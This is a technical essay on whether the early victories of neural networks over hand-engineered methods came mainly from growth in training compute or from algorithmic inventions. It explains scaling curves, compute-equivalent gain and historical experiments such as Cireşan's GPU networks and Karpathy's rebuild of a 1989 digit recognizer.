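# Moving along a scaling curve versus shifting it: compute and invention in the rise of learned methods

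## Training compute, performance curves and crossovers

Between about 2009 and 2017, computer programs that learn from examples overtook programs built on hand-written rules and hand-designed measurements in speech recognition, image recognition, translation and games such as Go. Some researchers emphasize that learning methods that had existed for years finally ran on enough computation to work well. Others emphasize the invention of techniques that reduced the computation needed for a given result. Both explanations can be true, so the dispute is over how much each factor contributed and whether either would have been enough alone.

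### Engineered and learned methods

In an engineered method, people decide which properties of the data matter and write code to measure them. A simple statistical classifier then sorts the inputs by these measurements, which are called features. In a learned method, the program learns its features from examples.

The ImageNet challenge, a yearly image-recognition contest that began in 2010, drew entries of both kinds. The programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organizers allowed five guesses per photograph because each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several objects. A program's top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of its five guesses matched the label.

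A team from Xerox won the 2011 contest with an engineered method that had a top-5 error of 25.8%. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier of the same family. The classifier converts the photograph to grayscale and computes SIFT descriptors at closely spaced points. Each descriptor is a list of numbers that summarizes the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch. The classifier compares these descriptors with a statistical model of the descriptors in all the training images and records the differences in one long list, the Fisher vector. It does this for eight areas of the picture (the whole, three strips and four quarters) and joins the results. A linear support vector machine, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, then picks the category.

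People chose the patch sizes, the descriptor and the eight areas, and the training data determined only the statistical model and the final weights. So an engineered method does learn, but late in the process and within limits that its designers set. The approach worked well for years. Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Why do linear SVMs trained on HOG features perform so well?*, called a similar pairing of hand-designed features and a linear classifier a de facto standard across many visual tasks. They argue that the features help partly by building prior assumptions about images into a classifier that would otherwise start from raw pixels.

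In 2012, a team from the University of Toronto won the contest with a neural network, now known as AlexNet, trained directly on the red, green and blue values of each image's pixels. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best engineered entry. A crossover is the point at which a learned method first outperforms the best engineered method on a task, and in this contest it came in 2012.

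A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights, and some constants that the units also add, are the network's parameters; AlexNet had 60 million. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm compares the output with the right answer and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the layers learn to detect useful patterns. In an image network, the first layers may pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into objects or faces (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Engineers call this end-to-end training because the same error signal shapes every stage, from the raw pixels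 to the label.

Training needs a finer measure of error than accuracy, the share of test cases that a program gets right, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer unchanged. It therefore uses the loss, a number that also reflects how confident the network was. A common version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.6 gives about 0.51, and 0.1 gives about 2.3. If the probability that a network gives to "cat" for a picture of a cat rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its answer is right both times, so its accuracy stays the same while its loss falls.

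Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their loss measures how little probability they gave to the text that followed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. He adds that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training.

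### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point; *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives 3.5 × 7.1 as an example. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues note that "compute" can also mean the chips themselves, or their speed in operations per second. Multiplying that speed by the running time gives the total number of operations.

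Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens operations, a rule used by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), among others, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Where developers do not publish such figures, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, multiply the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This estimate is rougher because it depends on how efficiently the software used the hardware.

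A chip that does arithmetic at half the old price halves the cost of a training run, but the run still takes the same number of operations. A change of method can reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same performance. The two savings look alike in a company's accounts, but on a chart of performance against operations, the change of method shifts the curve, while cheaper chips only let a developer afford a point further along the existing one.

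Price is also a poor guide to how much compute developers used, because spending rose. Thompson and colleagues report that the computing power behind leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, much faster than hardware improved, and that much of the increase came from running more machines for longer. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five to six days, while NoisyStudent, a 2019 image classifier, trained on about 1,000 specialized chips for six days.

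In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated slower growth from a larger sample of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, roughly in step with the improvement of chips, and about every six months from 2010, or about fourfold a year. The early trend is based on only 19 systems, but the change of pace is large. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), notable models averaged about 10^15 FLOP in 2010, and the largest model with a published figure used 10^25 in 2023. Comparing these two figures overstates the growth of a typical system, because the first is an average and the second is a record.

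None of these figures can settle what the extra operations bought. Methods were changing over the same years.

### The compute-performance curve

A compute-performance curve shows the best performance that a method reaches at each amount of training compute. It records only the best because the same amount of compute can train a large network on few examples or a small network on many, and a bad split wastes compute. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) traced such a curve by taking training runs of networks of different sizes, averaged over five random seeds, and keeping the lowest loss at each level of compute.

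The curves that come out of such experiments usually fit a simple formula, a power law, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes in this form:

loss = floor + A × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, and the other three quantities are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

The floor is the loss that would remain however much compute the method used. Some of it comes from the task, because many sentences could continue in several ways and even an ideal predictor would often be unsure of the next word. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the floor the irreducible loss and anything above it the reducible loss.

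The coefficient A sets how far the curve lies above the floor, so doubling A doubles the reducible loss at every level of compute. The exponent a sets how quickly that loss falls as compute grows. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, which is 32 times when a is 0.2 and 1,024 times when a is 0.1.

Real exponents can be even smaller. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found an exponent of about 0.054 for language models, using a version of the formula with no floor. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%, and halving the loss would take about 375,000 times the compute.

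This is why researchers draw the curve on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. On an ordinary axis running to 10^25 FLOP, every system from before 2015 would sit in one spot at the left edge. Logarithms also straighten the curve. Subtract the floor, take logarithms of both sides, and the formula becomes

log(loss − floor) = log A − a × log C

which is a straight line with slope −a. Without the subtraction, the line bends and levels out as the loss nears the floor. The floor is itself an estimate, and Zhao warns that an error in it can distort the exponent.

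The pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, in vision as well as language, but no one has established why. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines one popular suggestion, that the learning curve gets its shape from power laws already present in the data, such as the frequencies of words. The "law" is a summary of measurements, and Zhao stresses that it is reliable only while the network design, data, training procedure and test stay comparable from run to run. If one of them changes, the constants may change too.

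### Two routes to a crossover

Thompson and colleagues used a small simulation to show how a crossover can happen. They generated data in which 10 out of 1,000 possible factors mattered. An "expert" model used ten factors that a person had chosen, nine of which mattered. A "flexible" model used all 1,000 and had to learn which ones mattered. With little data the expert model did better, but it soon reached a plateau because it lacked one of the relevant factors. With enough data a flexible model overtook it, but needed far more computation.

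The flexible model needed 1,500 observations to match what a model with exactly the right ten factors achieved with 15. Adding a penalty that pushed the coefficients of useless factors toward zero cut this to 175, but it reduced computation by much less. The simulation used linear regression, so it illustrates how a crossover might work in a neural network but is not evidence that one occurred.

To illustrate the same situation with the power law and invented numbers, suppose an engineered method has a loss of 2.0 and has stopped improving. An older learned method has a floor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.1, and its loss is 3.0 with the 10^18 FLOP available to its developers. It needs to halve its reducible loss to match the engineered method.

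| What changes | Training compute | Loss of the learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^18 FLOP | 3.0 |
| 1,024 times the compute, same method | about 10^21 FLOP | 2.0 |
| A new method with half the old value of A | 10^18 FLOP | 2.0 |
| 32 times the compute, and a new method with A about 29% lower | about 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.0 |

In the second row, the developers move along the old curve. In the third, they shift to a better one, and the new method improves performance as much as using 1,024 times the compute would. This factor is called the method's compute-equivalent gain. The last row combines the two approaches in equal parts. Any further improvement puts the learned method ahead of its rival.

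Final scores alone are not enough to tell these histories apart. Knowing the compute helps, but each published system gives only one point on a curve, for one method at one budget. Telling the histories apart also requires knowing how the old method would have done with the new budget, or the new method with the old one.

### Why the answer matters

The two explanations imply different reasons for when learned methods won. If the methods lacked compute, they could not have won before processors were cheap and budgets large, even if earlier researchers had had the same ideas. If researchers instead lacked better methods, inventing them earlier might have brought some of those victories years sooner, on the computers of the time.

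Whether an advance comes from more compute or a new method also affects how much warning people get of it. Compute grows as companies buy chips and build data centers, which takes time and is hard to hide. A new method can spread as a few pages of code and run immediately on existing machines. According to an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, if such innovations are easy to copy, other laboratories soon catch up with the one that made the breakthrough, and people with far smaller budgets catch up later.

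Steady growth in compute can also bring surprises, because a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a test score. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time, with independent errors, solves about 11% of such problems; at 95% per step, it solves about 60%. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that critics attribute the suddenness partly to all-or-nothing scoring, while others reply that all-or-nothing success is often what counts in practice.

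Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models are subject to extra requirements. The European Union's threshold, for example, is 10^25 FLOP. A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a fixed level of performance only while the scaling curve stays the same. If methods improve, developers can reach the same performance with less compute and fall below the threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* objects to compute thresholds partly for this reason, citing models that train faster and more accurately with fewer operations.

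An alternative is to set limits on performance rather than training compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would apply however a developer reached it. It would not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which, as Kaplan notes, models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

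## What counts as moving along a curve and what counts as shifting it

Alongside Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Its chart plots loss against release date, as does the one Kaplan published for Anthropic's models. Larger training runs, better methods or both could produce the same steep line. Telling them apart requires plotting loss against compute and stating exactly what stays fixed as compute grows.

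### Compute-equivalent gain

Moving along the curve means giving the same method more training compute. Shifting the curve means changing the method so that the same performance takes less compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of a shift by comparing two models trained with the same compute, C, one with the old method and one with the new. It estimates C′, the compute the old method would need to match the new method's model. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Both methods must use compute as efficiently as possible, because otherwise part of the gain would only reflect a badly planned run.

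The gain may differ between small and large runs, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function, f(C):

new method with compute C/f(C) = old method with compute C (same performance)

If f(10^20) is 10, the new method needs only 10^19 FLOP to match what the old one does with 10^20.

Effective compute follows from this definition. Suppose a developer spends K operations on the new method, and the old method would need E operations to do as well. Then K = E/f(E), and so

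E = K × f(E)

E, the old method's compute, is the effective compute. With a constant gain of 10, a run of 10^20 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^21 FLOP. If the gain varies with scale, the developer has to use its value at E, not at K.

Often nobody has scaled the old method up to match the new one, because nobody would pay for the run. Davidson and colleagues therefore give only a lower bound on the gain in many cases. Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took an estimated 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain above 20. That inference uses GPT-3 as a stand-in for a similar but not identical model, a scaled-up Toolformer without tools.

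A gain is also specific to one measure of performance. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many others.

On a chart, a shift has a horizontal size (less compute for the same performance) and a vertical one (better performance for the same compute). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce a horizontal shift without a vertical one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Because the larger model has to exist first, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing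 performance but doesn't help a developer who has 10^25 FLOP to go beyond it.

### Four shapes of shift

In a parallel shift, the gain f is constant. On logarithmic axes, the new curve is the old one moved sideways, with the same slope. A single experiment is enough to measure the gain if it is already known to be constant.

If the new curve has a different slope, the gain depends on scale. Take two methods with the same floor whose reducible loss falls with exponents of 0.10 and 0.12, and let their curves meet at 10^12 FLOP. The new method with compute K matches the old one with compute C when

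(K / 10^12)^0.12 = (C / 10^12)^0.10

Solving for K and dividing C by the result gives

f(C) = (C / 10^12)^(1/6)

so every millionfold increase in the old method's compute multiplies the gain by ten.

| Old method's compute | Compute the steeper method needs | Its gain | Compute needed after a constant tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 FLOP | 10^7 | 0.1 | 10^5 |
| 10^12 FLOP | 10^12 | 1 | 10^11 |
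| 10^18 FLOP | 10^17 | 10 | 10^17 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 | 100 | 10^23 |

A researcher who tested both new methods only against the old one at 10^18 FLOP would find them equally good. At 10^24 FLOP, the steeper method's gain is ten times the other's. A quoted gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. When the old method uses 10^18 FLOP, the steeper method's gain is 10, but when the steeper method uses 10^18 FLOP, it matches an old run of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 16.

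Real gains can grow or shrink with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a difference in slope between two designs for language networks, the older LSTM and the transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two estimates of the gain from mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network work on each token. The estimates differ widely, at sevenfold for 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold for 10^20, but in both the gain rises with compute. The gain from filtering poor text out of the training data may instead shrink with scale. According to one paper that Forethought cites, filtering helps small runs, but a large enough run does best without it.

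A new method may also have a lower floor. To extend the earlier example, again with invented numbers, suppose the old method has a floor of 1.0, an exponent of 0.1 and a loss of 3.0 at 10^18 FLOP, and the new one differs only in having a floor of 0.8. The gain is about 2.6 at a loss of 3.0 and about 29 at a loss of 1.5. At a loss of 1.0 or below there is no finite gain, because the old method can't get there with any amount of compute. Likewise, there is no finite gain once a learned method passes an engineered method that has stopped improving, because more compute would not help the engineered method catch up.

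Gundlach and colleagues treat the floor as a property of the data and use the same value, 1.9, for every network they compare. On that view, two good learning methods share a floor, and the missing gain arises only when a method's own limitations make it level off above that floor, as happened with Thompson's "expert" model, which lacked one relevant factor.

Finally, a method can do worse than another at small scale and better at large scale. This is true of the steeper method in the table, whose gain is less than one below 10^12 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found something similar when they plotted the accuracy of image networks against the compute used so far in training. VGG-11, a 2014 design, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every accuracy that AlexNet reached, but its final accuracy was higher. Anyone who had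 compared the two using little compute would have kept AlexNet. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute can therefore prevent people from recognizing an invention, as well as reduce its value.

### Hard cases

Widening a network without changing its design seems to be a plain move along the curve, because it adds parameters and operations but no new idea. But someone must still decide what else changes with width. Gundlach and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth constant in their transformers, so the wider ones were also deeper, and they fitted a separate rule for each design to set how the learning rate should change with size.

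Some deeper networks do not train at all without a new trick. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train ShuffleNet, a compact image network, without batch normalization, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between layers. The network failed to train, although they suspected that carefully chosen starting weights would have fixed this. When a trick makes extra depth usable, the trick shifts the curve and the added depth is a move along the new one. Such a trick is an enabling invention, because extra compute would have brought little without it. Measured on a small network that trains with or without the trick, its gain can be a factor close to one, or almost no gain.

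Faster code for graphics processors neither moves along the curve nor shifts it, because, like cheaper chips, it only lowers the cost of the same operations. Hernandez and Brown left such savings, and savings from less precise arithmetic, out of their estimates. The distinction changes the numbers a great deal. In a public contest, the cost of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed for that accuracy fell only about tenfold, and over a longer period.

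The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, is harder to classify. Hernandez and Brown at first used schedules that cut the rate tenfold after 30 passes through the data, and many networks reached the target accuracy immediately after the cut. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues tested three common schedules on a small transformer and found differences of less than 5%. Changing the schedule can therefore look like a substantial invention or like nothing, depending on the target and on how well the earlier settings suited it.

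Splitting the same compute differently between model size and data raises a similar difficulty. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes as many operations as training a ten-billion-parameter model on two billion. The compute-performance curve shows results for the best split, so a better split only brings a poorly planned run up to the curve. But if nobody knows the best split, developers cannot reach that curve, and finding the rule for it improves their results just as a new design would. Hernandez and Brown counted such a finding as algorithmic efficiency when they shrank a ResNet to suit an easier target and cut compute by a factor of 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues likewise count the later switch from the "Kaplan" to the "Chinchilla" rule for language models as a change of algorithm.

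### When two systems use the same method

These verdicts depend on how much a "method" includes.

| Change | If the method is one exact recipe | If the method is a design with its best possible settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Move along the curve | Move along the curve |
| Deeper network with a new training trick | Shift, then move | Shift, then move |
| Faster GPU code | Neither | Neither |
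| Retuned learning rate | Shift | Neither; the old run lay off the curve |
| Better split between size and data | Shift | Neither; the old run lay off the curve |

Either definition becomes useless if taken too far. If the recipe fixes every setting, almost no one ever moves along a curve, because larger runs nearly always need some retuning. The invention explanation is then true by definition. If the method is as broad as "neural networks that learn from examples", every invention from ReLUs to attention counts as a better setting of one old method, which makes the compute explanation true by definition.

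Hernandez and Brown chose a line between these. They define scaling up an old method as adding compute, the parameters that go with it, enough data to avoid overfitting (memorizing the examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones) and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a lot of compute. That question is closer to what a historian wants to know, since such a team would surely have improved its methods too, but no one can observe the answer.

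"Some tuning" is vague, and old methods usually get less of it. For years researchers thought that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm, was inherently worse for transformers than the newer Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that nearly closed the gap with the right settings, though in their own comparison a version of Adam is still better by a factor of 1.67. They also removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, from their old language network, which lowered its best loss from 6.5 to 5.9. With the originally published settings, they would have overestimated the transformer's gain. They acknowledge that further tuning of the old design could change the result.

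The gain from an invention also depends on the method it is added to. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later improvements to the transformer one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to a factor of 3.55. When they undid all four together, the combined gain was only a factor of 1.33. A phrase such as "the gain from better normalization" is therefore incomplete without a description of the rest of the network.

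### What "which mattered more" can mean

Suppose that over ten years the compute available for a task grows from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, or about 2.5-fold a year, and that the old method stops improving beyond 10^19 FLOP. In the third year, someone finds a training trick that cuts the compute needed by a factor of four and also keeps the larger runs from failing.

One way to compare the two causes is to remove each in turn. Without the trick, only the first tenfold of the growth in compute would have helped, and without that growth the trick would have given only a factor of four, so neither would have gone far alone. Another way is to divide up the total gain. Compute grew by four powers of ten and the trick saved 0.6 of one, so the trick accounts for 13% of the gain. If we compare yearly rates instead, the trick contributed more than compute in the third year, a factor of four against 2.5,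 and nothing in any other year. The same history can therefore be used to argue that compute mattered more, that invention did, or that they were equally indispensable.

Patel and Han (2026) describe a real case of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. In their experiments with up to 10^19 FLOP, changes to language models between 2019 and 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7. They argue that this understates the benefit of the changes, which mainly made much larger amounts of compute usable, an effect that small experiments cannot measure.

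When a method's gain depends on scale, its share of the progress depends on whether the method or the added compute is counted first, even when both the old and new methods work at every scale. In the two-exponent example, suppose a developer moves from the old method with 10^18 FLOP to the steeper method with 10^22, which matches the old one at 10^24. Effective compute has grown a millionfold. If the compute is counted first, the method then adds a factor of 100, which is a third of the total in powers of ten. If the method is counted first, it adds a factor of 16, or 20% of the total. The Shapley rule from game theory averages the shares from the two orders.

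The difference can be large. Forethought, citing an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, gives an estimated gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the actual growth of compute. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions give a 155-fold gain. Most of the 21,400-fold gain therefore depended on larger training runs, even though an accounting of progress would attribute all of it to algorithms. The current version of the paper gives a smaller total, 3,360-fold by 2023, and both totals rely on extrapolation far beyond the experiments.

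Yearly rates of progress usually assume that the curve shifts in parallel. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fits a model in which performance depends on compute and on the year. It estimates that about nine months of algorithmic progress improves performance as much as doubling the compute, with a 95% interval from under four months to more than 25. The model gives small and large runs the same gain in any year, so it describes a parallel shift even if the true curves did not move that way.

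If the slopes differ, the measured rate of progress can rise without any new invention. When a developer keeps using the steeper method from the example and quadruples compute every year, that method's gain over the old one grows by about 32% a year. Measured against the steeper method itself, progress is zero. Gundlach and colleagues find the same difference when they extrapolate for one unchanging transformer design with mixture of experts, which they assume gives a constant twofold gain. The design's gain grows about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer.

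Comparing a new method with a recent one reduces this distortion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, in which case growing compute would inflate their estimates only slightly. Short intervals can mislead, however, when the models come from different companies. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that treating this as one month of progress implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

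## Graphics processors, ReLUs and dropout in the first victories, 2009 to 2012

Most published systems changed method, compute and data together. A few experiments from the first years of the learned methods' success, and one later reconstruction, changed only some factors, so they better test whether compute or invention explains the gains.

Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group behind AlexNet, helped to develop backpropagation in the 1980s. This algorithm starts from the error at a network's output and works back through the layers to find how each weight affected it. Networks trained this way could read handwriting but disappointed on harder tasks. *Why didn't neural networks work back in 1986* (Negruseri, 2016) reproduces the two summary slides from a talk in which Hinton gave four reasons: labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow,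 researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong non-linearity. A non-linearity is the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum.

Small datasets and slow computers are shortages of resources, whereas bad starting weights and a bad non-linearity are faults of method that someone could have corrected in 1986 by changing a few lines of code. Hinton's estimates of the shortages are impressions, and they vary between lectures. *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, puts computers at only thousands of times too slow and datasets at hundreds of times too small, and it leaves out the non-linearity. That lecture is about the 1990s, so a decade of faster computers may explain part of the difference. In his Turing Award lecture, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton credits several technical advances with making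 backpropagation work better but calls the increase in computing power the deciding factor.

### How the inventions work

Early networks mostly used S-shaped non-linearities, either the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which runs from −1 to 1. Both flatten at the ends. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of this function at every layer, and the logistic function's slope never exceeds 0.25. Eight layers of logistic units therefore shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4^8, or about 65,000, unless large weights compensate, so the early layers hardly learn. Tanh shrinks the signal less because its slope is 1 at the center, but a unit with a large positive or negative input still passes back almost none of it.

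A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, uses a simpler function:

f(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU's slope is 1 for any positive input, however large, so the error signal passes back through the unit unchanged. For a negative input the slope is 0, so that example does not change the unit's weights.

The weights also multiply the signal, so their starting values matter. Suppose each unit adds up 1,000 inputs and the starting weights are random, with a standard deviation of s. Ignoring the non-linearity, each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by s × √1000, or about 32s. If s is 0.01, the signal shrinks to about a third of its size at each layer and to a ten-thousandth after eight layers. If s is 0.1, the signal grows ten-thousandfold over the same eight layers. It keeps its size only if s is close to 0.03. The error signal shrinks or grows in the same way as it passes back through the layers.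 Good initialization mostly means choosing s to suit the number of connections.

Before this was well understood, researchers found a more elaborate way to get good starting weights, described in *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021). They trained the first layer, without labels, to produce features from which the input could be reconstructed. They then trained a second layer to do the same with the output of the first, and so on upward. Finally, they added an output layer for the labels and adjusted the whole network by backpropagation. This layer-by-layer pretraining left the weights at a workable scale and let the network learn from unlabeled examples, which were easy to obtain.

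Dropout reduces overfitting. For each training example, the program sets the output of each unit in the chosen layers to zero with a probability of, say, one half, so no unit can depend on any particular other unit being present. At test time the program uses all the units and halves their outputs to compensate. The result approximates the average of a huge number of networks that share their weights, and takes much less computation than training even a few of them separately.

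Training with ReLUs takes less compute, while pretraining and dropout reduce the number of labeled examples needed. Dropout also increases compute, because its noise slows learning.

### Plain networks on a graphics processor

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* whether deep networks trained by ordinary backpropagation really failed or only needed more training time. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Researchers had spent years reducing the error on MNIST with increasingly complicated methods.

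Their networks were deliberately old-fashioned. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, the non-linearity was tanh, and the starting weights were random. The networks used no pretraining or dropout. The hardware was new, with a graphics card running the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
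|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The first four rows are close to a pure move along the curve. About five times the training time cut the error from 0.49% to 0.35%, and only the largest network beat the earlier records of 0.39% and 0.40%. Training it without the graphics card would have taken about six months. The nine-layer network trained for almost as long as the largest one but did hardly better than the second smallest, which shows that the gain also depended on how the extra compute was used.

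The margin over the old record was only four images out of 10,000. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues lowered the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks, which again meant using more compute on the same method (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, but two details of their work weaken that conclusion. First, they rotated, stretched and bent the training images before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They credit these deformations with letting a network of 12 million weights generalize from 60,000 images. The elastic version, which imitates the wobble of a writer's hand, was invented in 2003. Second, they drew the starting weights uniformly from between −0.05 and 0.05. That gives a standard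 deviation of 0.029, almost exactly the value from the arithmetic above for layers of about 1,000 units. Whether by luck or experience, they avoided the bad initialization on Hinton's list.

The earlier record of 0.40% also belonged to a learned method, a convolutional network, so the 2010 result did not show learned methods overtaking engineered ones. The convolutional network's design was better suited to images, and it had done nearly as well seven years earlier as the big plain network did in 2010. On this task, compute and a better design could largely substitute for each other.

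### A 1989 network with modern methods

The opposite experiment applies new methods to an old network. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognize digits from handwritten zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misclassified 5.0% of 2,007 test images.

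Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist, rebuilt it in 2022. The original images seem to be lost, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size. His version had an error of 4.09% and trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop. He then added later techniques one after another, keeping the size of the network and the number of original images fixed.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the data | Test error |
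|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Loss based on the probability of the right answer, not squared error | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a newer training algorithm | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, with ReLUs in place of tanh | 80 | 1.59% |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors. The new loss eliminated every error on the training images but made the test result slightly worse. From then on the network's problem was overfitting, and the two large gains came from methods that reduce it. When Karpathy added only ReLUs to the original network, he saw no substantial gain. The network had so few layers that the error signal did not have far to travel, so ReLUs had little to fix.

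Compute increased in this experiment. Going from 23 passes through the training data to 80 would have stretched the original three days of training to more than ten. But extra passes alone did not substantially improve the original network. The image shifts and dropout were enabling inventions on a small scale because they made the extra training useful.

More data helped as well. With 100 passes over 50,000 training images, the error fell to 2.74% for the unmodified network and 1.25% for the network with the modern techniques. The unmodified network processed about 30 times as many images as in its original run, so the gain came partly from more compute. This network did better with modern methods on the small dataset than with the old methods on the large one.

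Karpathy did not train a larger version of the network, which would have allowed a direct comparison of invention with compute. After the changes in the table he had run out of easy improvements, and he judged that further large gains would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. He also chose his techniques with 33 years of hindsight and could test each one in minutes. In 1989 the five runs in the table would have occupied the workstation for about four weeks, not counting failed ideas.

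### Speech recognition

A typical speech recognizer of the 2000s cut a recording into short, overlapping frames and summarized each frame in a few hand-designed numbers. A Gaussian mixture model, which adds together many bell-shaped probability distributions, then estimated how well the frame matched each fragment of a speech sound. A hidden Markov model, which represents how these fragments follow one another, turned the estimates into words.

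In 2009 two of Hinton's graduate students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model. The network had up to eight hidden layers of a few thousand units each. They pretrained it layer by layer and ran it on graphics processors. On TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded speech, it performed only slightly better than the best earlier single system, according to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013).

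The approach did better on larger tasks. In 2010 essentially the same network beat the best systems for large vocabularies, and by 2012 Google was using a version in Android's voice search. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) combines results from four research groups and reports that deep networks beat Gaussian mixtures on a variety of benchmarks, sometimes by a large margin.

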